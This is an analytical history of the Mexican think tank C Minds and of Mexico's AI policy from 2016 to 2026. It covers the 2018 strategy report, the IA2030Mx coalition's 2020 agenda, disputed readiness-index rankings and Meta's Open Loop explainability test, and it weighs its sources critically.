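# C Minds and Mexican AI policy, 2016 to 2026

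## C Minds and the 2018 report on an AI strategy for Mexico

C Minds is a women-led think tank in Mexico City, founded by Constanza Gómez Mont, that works on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. It calls itself an "action tank" because it runs pilot projects as well as writing policy advice. Its role in Mexican AI policy began with *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution*, a report it wrote with the British consultancy Oxford Insights for the British Embassy in Mexico. In March 2018 the Office of the President drew on that work when it announced the country's first federal AI strategy, which was also the first in Latin America.

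The strategy was a government policy listing five actions, and the report was separate advice to the government. People have confused the two ever since, partly because the report is easier to find. Most accounts of how the report led to the strategy come from people who worked on them, so claims about its influence need some care.

### Gómez Mont and her organisation

Gómez Mont came to AI policy from urban development and social enterprise. According to the biography published with her article *Making Mexico's government more legitimate* (2017) for the Centre for Public Impact, she "co-founded" C Minds, which was then an "impact innovation agency". The British Council had named her a Climate Champion, and the British government had picked her for its International Leadership Programme. The report's funders therefore already knew her when the embassy commissioned it, though this does not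 show that the embassy favoured her.

In her later profiles, she is the founder of C Minds rather than a co-founder. She wrote one of them, the World Economic Forum's *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, in the first person, and in it she also mentions a seat in the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and an advisory role at the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Her interests have since moved towards nature conservation. According to ITIF's *Constanza Gómez Mont*, her profile at a Washington think tank, she runs NaturaTech LAC, a programme begun in 2024 that applies new technology to biodiversity in Latin America.

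It is unclear when C Minds began. Motherbase's *C Minds*, an entry in a business database, gives 2009. World AI Cannes' *Constanza Gomez Mont*, a speaker biography, credits her with 17 years of work through C Minds. The biography mentions NaturaTech LAC, so it cannot be older than 2024, which suggests a start in 2007 or a little later. Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo*, an account of a policy meeting on AI and big data, lists "C Minds by PIDES" as a participant. C Minds probably grew out of an older organisation called PIDES, and the longer counts of its age may include those years.

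An internship notice at Harvard's centre for Latin American studies, DRCLAS's *C Minds*, describes the organisation in its early years as a "tech4impact agency" with headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Mexico City. It aimed to use new technology for social and economic development in Mexico and the rest of Latin America. AI was one of several lines of work. Interns could also study blockchain for public services, help with open banking, or advise local governments on their digital plans.

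C Minds appears to earn its money project by project. The intern's duties included helping to draft financing proposals. Gómez Mont told the World Economic Forum that she had consulted for the Inter-American Development Bank, the World Bank, the United Nations, embassies, and national and city governments. New America's *Constanza Gomez Mont* adds Microsoft, Meta, Google and Huawei to the bodies she has advised or partnered with, and ITIF adds the German development agency GIZ. None of these profiles gives a budget or separates paying clients from unpaid partners, so they do not show how far C Minds has depended on any one funder.

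C Minds has a small staff. Motherbase estimates 13 people, though that figure may be only a rough guess. Besides the founder, two staff members were important to the early AI work. Cristina Martínez Pinto directed the AI for Good Lab. Claudia del Pozo "collaborated in the design of" C Minds and later directed another of its labs, according to her biography in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021).

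### Federal digital policy under Peña Nieto

The report's main official audience was the National Digital Strategy Coordination, a unit in the Office of the President. Enrique Peña Nieto, president from December 2012 to November 2018, ran federal digital policy through this unit. Alejandra Lagunes headed it for most of that time and later, as a senator, led an alliance on AI in Congress.

The unit's main product was gob.mx, a single website for federal services. A decree of 3 February 2015 required every part of the federal administration to connect its online procedures to the site using existing resources. Yolanda Martínez, also of the unit, reported its results in slides for a Peruvian business conference, IPAE's *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones* (2018). By September 2018 the site offered more than 5,500 digital services, and 267 public bodies were publishing open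 data. The unit considered 94% of the digital strategy's 69 lines of action complete. Martínez also cited the growth in internet users from 40.9 million in 2012 to 79.1 million in 2017, which had many causes besides the strategy.

AI came late to this programme. It shared one slide, on emerging technologies, with blockchain and a plan for automated manufacturing. The web address that Martínez gave for the government's "national AI strategy" in the autumn of 2018 belonged to IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies that C Minds had helped to found that year.

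### Who commissioned the report and who wrote it

The fullest account comes from two participants. Zapata and Gomez-Mont (2020) wrote *Mexico*, a policy brief for the Latin American development bank CAF, as "the leaders of the initiative from government and civil society". Enrique Zapata was the leader from government, and had moved to CAF by the time they wrote. In an article on the same events, they dated the start to 2017, when the Mexican government decided to open a national conversation about AI. The first step was to find out how ready the country was.

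By their account, the Mexican and British governments commissioned the study together through the UK's Prosperity Fund, which supports economic development in middle-income countries. Martínez Pinto credited only the British Embassy in an interview with Malta Business Weekly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes Mexico, credited only the Mexican government in *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, a chapter on the region's AI policies. These accounts are broadly compatible if the embassy placed the contract and supplied British money while Mexican officials backed the project and expected to use the result. The embassy also had its own reasons to take part. At the meeting that Tecnológico de Monterrey wrote up, the embassy official Chris Wolf called Mexico a strategic partner and said that Britain planned to fund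 work there on the business environment, the digital economy and digital policy.

It is less certain how the two organisations split the work. The OECD cites the report under the name of Emma Martinho-Truswell, of Oxford Insights, "et al.", which suggests that the British side led the writing. C Minds had the local contacts, so it plausibly did much of the consultation. But none of the participants says in their accounts who did which chapters or tasks. Gómez Mont told the World Economic Forum that her organisation "led" the Mexican AI effort, including the report, but this is a claim by one of two co-authors.

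According to Martínez Pinto, the team first mapped the main people and institutions in Mexican AI across government, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society, then interviewed 68 experts about obstacles and opportunities in the field. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give the number of experts as more than 80, which may include people who contributed in meetings rather than interviews. Either way, the team consulted a fairly small group of specialists, though it later let anyone edit the text online as a "living document".

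### The estimate of jobs exposed to automation

Zapata and Gomez-Mont gave the headline figure as 19% of all jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, "potentially" exposed to automation. The two figures are consistent, since they imply a total of about 51.6 million jobs, which is roughly the number of people working in Mexico at the time, including informal workers.

Sources differ on the period the labour estimates cover. Zapata and Gomez-Mont wrote of the next 15 years, while Malta Business Weekly, after speaking to Martínez Pinto, gave the next 20. Both figures go back to people at C Minds, and neither comes with an explanation of how the team arrived at the estimate. Studies of this kind usually score either whole occupations or the separate tasks within them by how easily a machine could do them, then count the workers involved. The choice between occupations and tasks can change the result severalfold.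 Exposure also does not necessarily mean job loss, since a worker whose tasks change may well keep the job. The 19% figure, over a horizon of 15 to 20 years, is best read as a rough indication that the question was worth a government's attention.

### What the authors recommended

The report divided its recommendations into five groups and classified them as short, medium or long term. *Mexico AI Strategy*, a page by DataGovHub, a research centre at George Washington University, lists the concrete proposals, though the page's title is incorrect.

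The first group of recommendations dealt with government. The report called for an AI steering group and an Office for AI that would help departments carry out a national strategy. The reason, according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, was that AI could improve services such as health, education and social care, and make ministries' internal work more efficient.

On research, the central proposal was a national centre for AI research, along with closer ties between universities and industry. The authors also asked the government to map where industry needed AI, offer incentives for research and reform intellectual property law. They proposed a "data sandbox" too, meaning a controlled setting in which companies and researchers could share data. (A regulatory sandbox is a different scheme, in which a regulator lets firms test products under supervision.)

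Under the report's proposals on skills, schools would teach computational thinking from primary level. Universities would offer more master's and doctoral places in AI and data science, and would also teach AI outside computer science departments. Civil servants would get official training programmes and certificates.

The 2018 report recommended that the government keep up its open data infrastructure and build datasets that represented Mexico's own population. A system trained on foreign data may work badly for Mexicans. The report also called for privacy law reform and recommended that INAI, then the country's independent authority for transparency and personal data, review the data protection rules.

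The last group of recommendations covered ethics and regulation. The report proposed a Mexican AI ethics council that would issue guidelines and award quality marks to systems that met them. It also called for a review of competition law, on the grounds that existing rules took too little account of the value of data.

Several items on this long list required Congress to change the law, and others needed many years of funding, but Peña Nieto's government had less than one year left.

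### What the 2018 strategy took up

The Office of the President announced the strategy in March 2018. It seems to have taken the form of a web announcement: lecture slides by ivanvladimir cite it as a communiqué from the presidency on gob.mx. When the OECD came to compare Latin American strategies a few years later, it could not review Mexico's because the text was no longer publicly available. What follows therefore rests mainly on Zapata and Gomez-Mont, who give five actions:

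1. Set up an AI sub-commission under the Office of the President, with official places for industry, civil society, universities and some local governments.
2. Identify how industry was using AI and what it needed, through a survey by the telecommunications industry chamber, and collect good examples from within government.
3. Put the report's medium- and long-term recommendations out to public consultation.
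4. Support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20.
5. Keep the work going through changes of administration, and build towards an official national AI policy.

The sub-commission matches the report most closely, since it did the job of the proposed steering group. It became part of an existing body, the interagency commission for electronic government (CIDGE). Martínez Pinto attributes the sub-commission's creation to the report's recommendations, and the overlap makes that believable. The second action also closely follows the report, which recommended mapping industry's needs.

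The government adopted little else directly. The five actions do not include the national research centre, the data sandbox, the ethics council, the changes to privacy, competition and intellectual property law, or the plans for schools and universities. The separate Office for AI is also missing, and a sub-commission of officials and invited members costs much less than an office with staff. The government left any of these proposals that were medium or long term for consultation, which IA2030Mx then took on. It kept roughly what the Office of the President could do without new money or new laws. Elections were due in July, so this may have reflected realism as much as lack of ambition. Martínez Pinto herself called changes of administration the main challenge to creating and sustaining a strategy.

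The fourth action had some results. Zapata and Gomez-Mont report that Mexico started a 34-country working group at the United Nations and led another on emerging technologies in a Latin American network of digital government agencies. They do not connect either group to a recommendation in the report.

Malta Business Weekly dates the report's publication to June 2018, three months after the strategy it supposedly informed, but the OECD and the technology news site Contxto, in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, both put the report first. In the third action, the government promised in March to consult on the report's recommendations, which it could hardly have done unless it already had them. Officials of the digital strategy unit had also been at the same policy meeting as both sets of authors. Most likely, officials worked from a draft or a summary, and the authors released the finished text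 in June. This explanation relies on Zapata and Gomez-Mont's wording of the third action from two years later. In the OECD's version, the consultation is about AI's opportunities and challenges in general.

### Why trackers mistake the report for the strategy

A foreign embassy commissioned the 2018 report, two private organisations wrote it, and the government adopted only part of what they proposed. Its title includes the word "towards", and it proposed an Office for AI to help carry out a national strategy that did not yet exist. DataGovHub mistakes the report for the strategy itself, describing its five groups of recommendations as the focus of "Mexico's national AI strategy". As a result, DataGovHub records that the government did not consult the public on its AI strategy, although a public consultation was one of the actual strategy's five actions.

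Other lists mix the documents in different ways. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* credits Mexico's strategy to IA2030Mx and the economy ministry and links to a 2019 summary of the coalition's agenda. However, its description of the strategy's contents resembles the government's actions of March 2018. The OECD's online collection of AI policies has an entry for the report itself, *En miras hacia una Estrategia de IA en México*. In another entry, the OECD labels the coalition's agenda an active "National AI strategy" that started in 2018.

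The report was easy to confuse with the official strategy because the official text was short and later hard to find, while the report had a similar name and plenty of detail. C Minds added to the confusion. Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile calls the report a "National Government Policy White Paper", which makes it sound like an official publication.

The confusion also affects a claim that C Minds and its partners repeat, that Mexico was among the first ten countries with an AI strategy. Contxto ranks it tenth. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a strategy. Tim Dutton's early and influential list included Mexico by late June 2018, in the version that Botterman (2018), in *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, forwarded to a mailing list. By December, Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, was describing "a variety of forms of AI strategies" in 18 countries that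 had followed Canada, whose strategy he identified as the first with full funding. Academic comparisons such as García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, also include Mexico. But the strategies being counted were very unequal. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* lists £950 million in funding for Britain's strategy and gives no figure for Mexico's.

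### The federal AI principles of November 2018

In November 2018, before leaving office, the government also published general principles for AI in the federal administration and a guide for analysing the impact of AI systems. There were 14 principles, according to the OECD's *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, and no other country in the region had yet issued anything similar for its public sector. Officials adapted both documents from Canadian models.

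Under the guide, agencies were to check whether an AI system did what they had bought or built it to do, and to explain to users how it reached decisions and what benefits and risks it carried. They had to build controls on personal data, including consent, into the design from the start, and reduce the risk that biased data would lead to discrimination. They also had to let people dispute decisions that a system made about them. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that measures like these helped to lay "the legal bases" for governing AI in the public sector. That seems generous, since the OECD policy database entry *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* classes the guide as self-regulation, alongside codes of conduct and guidelines, and records no evaluation of it.

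The same entry lists three responsible bodies: the National Digital Strategy Coordination, the AI sub-commission and the ministry for the civil service. C Minds is not among them. The government also consulted expert groups whose members the entry does not identify, so someone from C Minds could have contributed, but nothing shows that anyone did. Martínez Pinto left the principles out when she listed the report's policy results, and Gómez Mont does not claim them in her World Economic Forum profile, though she claims the other results there. The report had called for ethical guidelines and codes of practice, so C Minds has at most an indirect link to the principles, which officials finished only weeks before a new president took office on 1 December.

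## After the change of government: the IA2030Mx coalition and the 2020 agenda

Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president on 1 December 2018, and most federal work on the AI strategy stopped. Zapata and Gomez-Mont, who had led the strategy, concede that the government's digital work largely "took a halt with a shift in policy priorities". The IA2030Mx coalition carried on without the presidency and published a national AI agenda in late 2020. The agenda was a civil society proposal, and the federal government does not appear to have adopted it.

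### What lapsed in December 2018

The 2018 strategy had no law behind it and no known budget, so López Obrador did not have to repeal anything to end it, and it lasted only as long as officials chose to work on it.

The main loss was probably the AI sub-commission. Nothing shows that it kept working under the new government. The OECD's database entry for Mexico, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, has a field for the mechanisms that coordinate AI work across government. That field describes the founding of IA2030Mx and does not mention the sub-commission.

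There was more progress on the promise to support Mexico's role in international forums. Mexico signed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, and from 2020 the foreign ministry nominated experts to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Javier Juárez, a commissioner at the telecoms regulator, sat on an OECD expert group. But the regulator was independent of the president, so his work in the group is weak evidence of the presidency's interest in AI.

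The new government's National Development Plan for 2019–2024 provided for a National Digital Strategy. The National Digital Strategy Coordination, the unit that had issued the earlier AI strategy, published a list of key actions for preparing the new one. The advisory council of the telecommunications regulator, the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), examined the list in a set of recommendations on AI from around mid-2021. It found that none of the actions provided for designing AI policy or regulation, or for carrying out the necessary work in a coordinated and continuous way. The council argued that strategy and coordination are essential because AI concerns so many authorities, at different levels and in different branches of government. This was its answer to the possible objection that nobody had yet shown AI to be important enough for a national plan.

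This is the best evidence from the time on what the federal plans contained, but the council was judging a list of planning actions and wrote about halfway through López Obrador's six-year term. It also wanted the IFT to have a larger role in AI policy, which gave it a reason to stress the gap.

Austerity may also have been a factor. In *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, Flores (2025) names Mexico's austerity policy as an obstacle to AI projects of all kinds and argues that it keeps the country a user of foreign technology. It would help to explain why nobody built the research centre that the 2018 report had proposed. Zapata and Gomez-Mont's "shift in policy priorities" is a better explanation for the loss of the sub-commission, which would have cost very little to keep.

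### The IA2030Mx coalition

Three accounts differ on how the coalition began. Zapata and Gomez-Mont wrote that the government launched it in 2018, in partnership with industry, civil society and universities. Martínez Pinto of C Minds told Malta Business Weekly that it came out of the 2018 report's recommendations and that C Minds "cofounded and co-led" it. The OECD entry describes a "citizen coalition" founded by nine institutions "from all sectors", while Zapata and Gomez-Mont count ten. The tenth may have been the government, though neither source lists the founders.

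The accounts are consistent if outgoing officials helped set up a body that could continue after they left office. That would fit the aim of having the strategy survive a change of administration, and would explain why the federal digital unit gave the coalition's web address as the address for its own strategy.

By mid-2020 the coalition had more than 110 participating institutions, according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont. That number shows the coalition could attract names from well beyond the circle of experts the 2018 team had interviewed, but not how many of the institutions did any work. The coalition's aims, as Flores lists them, included widening public debate about AI, making knowledge of it accessible to everyone and adapting the OECD principles to Mexican conditions.

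C Minds co-founded the coalition and chaired the work on the agenda when that work began at the end of 2019. Since the coalition had taken over the promised consultation on the 2018 report, C Minds was consulting people on proposals it had helped to write. The role could give a small think tank considerable influence, since the chair of such a process usually has a say in which questions people discuss and how the answers are written up. Nothing suggests that C Minds misused its position, but the agenda's similarity to the report is not independent confirmation that the report was right.

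### How the coalition made the 2020 agenda

The consultation had two main stages. The first was a national survey on AI. Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that it reached more than 1,500 respondents across all the states of Mexico. This was a far wider base than the 68 expert interviews behind the 2018 report, but not necessarily a representative one, because people who answer a survey about AI tend to be interested in it already, and she did not explain how the coalition had found them.

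For the second stage the coalition set up six working groups, which were to develop recommendations for a national strategy "bottom-up". Zapata and Gomez-Mont list them as follows:

- AI ethics
- governance, government and public services
- research and development
- skills, capacities and education
- data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity
- Mexicans abroad

The first five groups matched the five areas of the 2018 report almost exactly, so they covered the many proposals that Peña Nieto's government had not taken up. The coalition added cybersecurity to the group on data and infrastructure, and it created a sixth group on Mexicans abroad. The IFT council gives that group's theme as bringing Mexicans abroad closer, which presumably meant drawing on the many Mexican researchers and engineers who work in other countries. The report had treated "ethics and regulation" as one area, but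 none of the coalition's six groups had regulation in its name.

The IFT council lists five themes in the finished agenda because it groups ethics with governance, government and public services. The OECD entry lists all six separately and gives the start year as 2018, when the coalition was founded. The council wrote that civil society, universities and industry, with some government representatives, had outlined a national AI strategy in 2019, and that the coalition released its agenda at the end of 2020. These dates most likely mark stages of the same project.

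The agenda was meant as an action plan for government, universities, civil society and industry. According to the OECD entry, its goals were to make companies more competitive, contribute to inclusive development and narrow inequality, while laying ethical foundations for AI and limiting its social and environmental risks. Goals this broad are easier for 110 institutions to agree on, but it is hard to tell later whether anyone has met them. The IFT council pointed to a more practical obstacle, the need for public authorities, companies and social organisations to act on the plan. The coalition could ask them to act but could not require it.

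### How the government responded

No federal body is known to have adopted the agenda, paid for it or told anyone to carry it out. The closest link is the OECD entry, which lists the economy ministry alongside IA2030Mx as responsible for developing the strategy. Officials had also taken part in the 2019 work. This suggests that some of them were sympathetic, but neither the listing nor their participation shows a commitment to the agenda.

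The fullest official reaction came from the IFT council, which advised a regulator and could not speak for the government. It listed the agenda among the most recent Mexican work on AI, then recommended to the IFT's board that the regulator promote public investment in AI and inform people about its uses and ethical principles. It also recommended that the IFT sign an agreement with the competition authority and consider making companies keep records that explain their algorithms. Some of this resembles the 2018 report, which had asked for a review of competition law, but the overlap is too general to credit to C Minds, and the council also drew on work at UNESCO, the European Union and the international standards bodies.

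The council judged that initiatives like the coalition's, in which various organisations of academics and businesses promoted action on AI, were insufficient because they lacked continuous and coordinated participation by government.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont wrote in 2020 that the coalition's members were also taking part in legislative initiatives on AI. Congress passed no law specifically on AI during López Obrador's term.

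### Whether Mexico had a national strategy

The main evidence that the agenda became a national AI strategy is its OECD entry, which classes it as one with the status "active". The entry is less convincing in detail, because the objectives it lists are the five actions that the Office of the President announced in March 2018, in nearly the same words that Zapata and Gomez-Mont use for them. It therefore merges a lapsed government policy with a later civil-society proposal.

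The entry lists the National AI Alliance (ANIA) "and other actors" as responsible for implementation. ANIA was set up in Congress in 2023, so someone must have edited the entry at least five years after the strategy's supposed start. The entry doesn't name anyone who was responsible before ANIA existed.

The estimated budget is €120,000 a year. That might pay for a coalition's running costs, such as a few staff and some events, but not for the research, training and infrastructure that the themes cover. The entry does not identify who supplied the money. It lists an evaluation, but the results are not public, and the description mentions only that the coalition's board had set itself specific and measurable objectives. The same board writes the progress reports, so any assessment was probably internal.

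The OECD was more careful when it posted the document in January 2022, as *Mexico, Mexican National AI Agenda (2018-2030)* (2022), adding a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own. A librarian at the Australian National University later catalogued that copy under the wrong author and year, as the OECD's *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial* (2018), but correctly gave it the subject heading "NGO or Civil Society Document".

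Mexico has mostly stayed on regional lists of countries with AI strategies because the wording is loose. The OECD and the development bank CAF reviewed the region's governments in *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), and the OECD's summary puts Mexico among seven countries that "have developed, or are developing" a national strategy. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez also include Mexico, but they write that Colombia decreed a policy and Brazil has a strategy, while Mexico is considered the first in the region to have started creating one.

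Other authors say that Mexico has no AI strategy. In a 2024 post on its Latin America blog, the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote that the country lacked a national vision and strategy for AI and that efforts to develop one had stalled. Buenrostro Mercado, of the Mexican technology research centre INFOTEC, finds no national instrument to coordinate work on AI in industry. In *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* (2026), Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid, economists at Mexico's national university, list the lack of a "comprehensive" strategy and poor continuity in digital policy among the country's critical weaknesses. They cite the 2018 report for an estimate of what automation could add to the world economy, but evidently do not think it left Mexico with a strategy.

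The second group is right about the years after 2018. Mexico had a modest federal strategy from March 2018 until the change of government that December, and then only a proposal for one during López Obrador's term. In 2025, slides on the site of the federal science ministry, Secihti, accurately described the strategy as "launched" in 2018 and the agenda as "proposed" in 2020.

### The fall from 22nd to 68th in the readiness index

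People who argue that Mexico lost ground often cite the Government AI Readiness Index, Oxford Insights' ranking of how well placed governments are to use AI in public services. The Wilson Center wrote that Mexico fell from 22nd in 2018 to 68th in 2023. The Secihti slides cite UNESCO for the same drop of 46 places. *AI in Mexico* (2025), on the industry blog Capacity Mexico Connect, attributes the drop partly to the change of government.

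The comparison is invalid, partly because there seems to have been no 2018 edition. The first edition came out in December 2017, when IoT Tech News' *UK government AI readiness index* (2017) reported it, and the next came out in 2019. The trade publication MeriTalk counted the 2021 edition as the fourth, which rules out one in 2018. The 22nd place must therefore come from the 2017 ranking.

That ranking covered only OECD members. *Singapore and UK pull ahead in global AI ranking* (Robbins, 2019) reports that Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2019* (2019) expanded it to 194 countries and territories, 159 of them new. The first edition must therefore have ranked about 35 governments. In a field of that size, 22nd is in the bottom half, while 68th would be in the top half of a field of 160, the size of the 2021 edition. Mexico could have dropped dozens of places without its government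 getting any worse, because Oxford Insights had added countries that scored higher, such as Singapore, which is not in the OECD and ranked first in 2019.

Oxford Insights also revised its ranking method for the 2019 edition, and by 2021 it used 42 indicators, nine more than in 2020. A country's rank could change because of what the new indicators measured.

The 2019 result also fits badly with the idea that the change of government caused a sudden collapse. AI4D's *The Government AI Readiness Index 2019* ranked Mexico first in Latin America, ahead of Uruguay and Chile. DataIQ's *The UK is AI ready according to index* added that only Mexico and Uruguay in the region had AI strategies or were developing them. Mexico was still getting credit for a strategy that its new government had stopped working on. Some real decline after 2019 is likely, because Brazil and Colombia were adopting policies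 while Mexico's lapsed. The 46-place figure doesn't measure that decline, which would require following the same set of countries from 2019 onwards and allowing for changes in the indicators.

The organisations behind the index and the claim also had an interest in Mexico having an AI strategy, and a steep fall in the ranking helped their case. Oxford Insights, which advises governments for a living, co-wrote the 2018 report with C Minds. Its chief executive, Richard Stirling, wrote in the foreword to its *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2022) that "every government can do more". The Wilson Center published its post to introduce a joint project with the Eon Institute, a think tank that had left C Minds the year before. None of this suggests that anyone rigged the ranking.

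### Whether the coalition preserved the work

In a defence of the effort published in June 2020, Zapata and Gomez-Mont argued that the halt in government should not overshadow what Mexico had achieved, because the coalition had brought the country's AI community together and given other sectors a stake in continuing. In the related article, they called the coalition's work "stronger than ever" and offered Mexico as "a blueprint for other governments".

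Both were judging their own work. Their admission that federal work had stopped is credible because it hurt their case. Their praise for the coalition needs more support, and they wrote it some months before the agenda came out. They also called Mexico one of the few countries with an "official roadmap" right after explaining that the government had moved on to other things.

An outside source, the IFT council, confirms that the coalition finished the agenda, which many volunteer coalitions would not have managed in a pandemic and without a government client. In 2025, Flores still called IA2030Mx an "ongoing" initiative and credited it with research, scholarships and training programmes. Her account is weak evidence of what the coalition did, because she gives no examples, cites only the coalition's own website and repeatedly gets its name wrong.

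Organizations outside the coalition also kept AI policy under discussion. The IFT held a forum on the ethics of intelligent systems in January 2018, two months before the federal strategy. That same year, Centro México Exponencial drew up its own guidelines for a national AI strategy. Mexico would probably have continued to discuss AI policy without C Minds.

The coalition kept the 2018 report's list of topics and a network of people willing to work on them, but it could not replace the sub-commission, which had given those people an official place in the federal government. Zapata and Gomez-Mont advised other countries to secure both public and private funding and to involve other branches and levels of government early. Mexico's strategy was short of funding and of this early involvement when López Obrador took office.

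## Testing AI rules with companies and working with international bodies, 2019 to 2023

After López Obrador took office, C Minds had little federal AI policy left to advise on. It instead partnered with a development bank, a German aid agency, the state of Jalisco and Meta. Its founder also joined international expert groups. In Open Loop Mexico, the project closest to regulation, ten companies tested a draft rule on explaining AI systems to users. There is no evidence that a Mexican regulator used the results.

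### The AI for Good Lab and the Inter-American Development Bank

C Minds ran its early AI work through Martínez Pinto's AI for Good Lab. DRCLAS described the lab's focus as ethics and "democratizing the potential for impact of AI". In Opinno's *How artificial intelligence can benefit everyone*, Martínez Pinto described working on federal and local public policy. In her World Economic Forum profile, Gómez Mont credits the lab with the 2018 report, the IA2030Mx coalition and a later project in Jalisco. That is nearly everything C Minds had done on AI by then, so "AI for Good Lab" was probably a name for the whole AI programme rather than for a separate unit.

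C Minds' most important new partner was the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. The bank was setting up fAIr LAC, an initiative to promote responsible use of AI in social services. According to the bank's summary of *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020), the bank designed the initiative "in collaboration with C Minds" and with advice from experts in the region. Under fAIr LAC, the bank and its partners would run pilot projects, write tools for checking the quality of data and models, and encourage public debate about AI.

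The study came out in May 2020 and was one of the initiative's first products. It covered the whole region and briefly described 12 countries. The bank wanted a fuller record of who was using AI for social purposes and how. C Minds had done similar work for the 2018 report, but its staff were now also helping the bank develop the field they were describing. The study is more useful as a guide to activity in the field than as evidence that AI had improved social services.

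C Minds went on to hold several roles in the initiative. fAIr LAC's *Who we are* lists it as an expert adviser on tools, an allied organisation and a partner of the Jalisco hub. The donors, Google, Microsoft and Telefónica, are also listed as expert advisers. Companies that sold AI were therefore helping to fund an initiative on responsible AI and advising on its tools. C Minds would later encounter the same arrangement with Meta.

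### A state government as partner

C Minds worked with the government of Jalisco, the state that includes Guadalajara, after the presidency had lost interest. The IDB set up four fAIr LAC hubs, in Jalisco, Costa Rica, Colombia and Uruguay. According to fAIr LAC, the bank led the Jalisco hub together with the state government, C Minds and the Guadalajara campus of Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university.

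Much of the hub's programme was for start-ups, including an accelerator called PASIA, hackathons, free monthly talks, and workshops on AI tools and venture capital. The organisers preferred, but did not require, start-ups that worked on one of the state's priorities, which were health, education, the environment and the state government's digital services. Researchers were developing systems for the same problems. The organisers' examples of these problems included the seven million Mexicans with diabetes and the number of pupils who leave secondary school early.

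Gómez Mont calls the hub the Global South's "first living lab" for AI in social policy and social enterprise. The IDB describes it more modestly, and its description covers what the partners offered but not the results, such as the number of start-ups that finished the accelerator or any public service that changed as a result. The hub does show that C Minds could still get a Mexican government to share the leadership of an AI project, although it no longer had such an arrangement at federal level.

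### ImpactIA and the foreign ministry

One part of the federal government, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, did keep working with C Minds, on a project called ImpactIA that also involved the German development agency GIZ. C Minds coordinated online sessions to teach officials what AI could do for public services. The project was also meant to produce policy recommendations and speed up the economic recovery from the pandemic. This description comes from C Minds itself, in *Strengthening Online Privacy and Security Guidelines Could Benefit Over 30Million Children*, a page about its Eon Resilience Lab.

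C Minds created the Eon lab, the newer of the two labs, in 2020 to help society cope with fast technological change. Claudia del Pozo directed it. In an April 2022 interview, *Working Toward the Ethical, Responsible Use of AI* (Gozain, 2022), del Pozo said the lab was running a course on AI for officials and policymakers. This was probably ImpactIA.

The foreign ministry, which also nominated Mexico's experts to the Global Partnership on AI, had some reason to follow AI when the presidency did not. But it does not run hospitals, schools or benefits, and training alone would not have given anyone the money or authority to introduce AI in those services. C Minds does not name the agencies that took part or any recommendation that a ministry adopted.

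### How Open Loop Mexico worked

Open Loop is a Meta programme for testing technology policy. Its main method is the policy prototype, a draft rule that volunteer companies try out before any regulator adopts it. The organisers write the draft or take an existing one, and the companies apply it to their own products and report what was unclear, impractical or useful. According to Open Loop, the results are meant to improve the rule or inform lawmakers.

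The Mexican test dealt with transparency and explainability. Transparency broadly means being open about how an AI system works and what data it uses. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for its output. For example, a bank might be transparent by telling customers that software scores loan applications, but a customer whose application the software turned down would also need an explanation to learn why.

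Meta, the Eon Resilience Lab and the IDB (through fAIr LAC) ran the project, with support from INAI, the data protection authority. The three organisations set out to develop a governance framework, which served as the draft rule, and a playbook with practical guidance on following it. The draft covered AI systems in general, including those that make automated decisions. Ten Mexican companies that used AI tested it from February to August 2021, and the report appeared in August 2023.

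Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability*, the programme's summary of the project, groups the main findings and recommendations under four headings:

- **Clarity and effectiveness:** users and others with a stake in a system should be able to understand its internal workings.
- **Viability:** the benefits of transparency and explainability should outweigh the costs and effort of providing them.
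- **Comprehensive explanations:** companies should explain briefly and simply why a system reached a decision and how it processed data.
- **User experience:** explanations should appear while people are using the product, through notifications, messages and visual aids.

These points show roughly what the organisers wanted from companies, but they are too general to serve as a legal text. A regulator would still have to decide which systems the rule covered, how much detail was enough and what would happen to a company that explained nothing. The third recommendation also involves a trade-off, because an explanation short enough to read in a notification will leave out much of how the system works, while a complete one may be useful only to specialists.

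The recommendation on viability suggests that cost came up during the test, but Open Loop's summary gives no figure. Del Pozo spoke about cost more directly in the 2022 interview, though she was describing C Minds' general experience rather than these ten companies. She told Gozain that companies tended to see ethical use of AI as "an extra expense" and usually had other priorities. She argued that they underestimated the risk, because careless use of AI could lose them their users' trust.

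Del Pozo did not think every system had to be explainable. She objected to what she described as a ban on "black-box" algorithms in the European Union's proposed AI Act, because systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are sometimes more accurate than people. She wanted regulators to consider such bans case by case. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results, but it had no general ban on black-box algorithms. Still, her view fits the Mexican recommendations, which treat explanation as something to weigh against its drawbacks rather than as an absolute right.

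The report appeared two years after the test ended, a long time in this field. In April 2022, eight months after the companies had finished, Del Pozo was still describing the project as under way. The Mexican companies had tested their systems in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and turned public attention to systems that write text. By the time the report appeared, the Eon lab was leaving C Minds to become the separate Eon Institute.

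### Why it was not a regulatory sandbox

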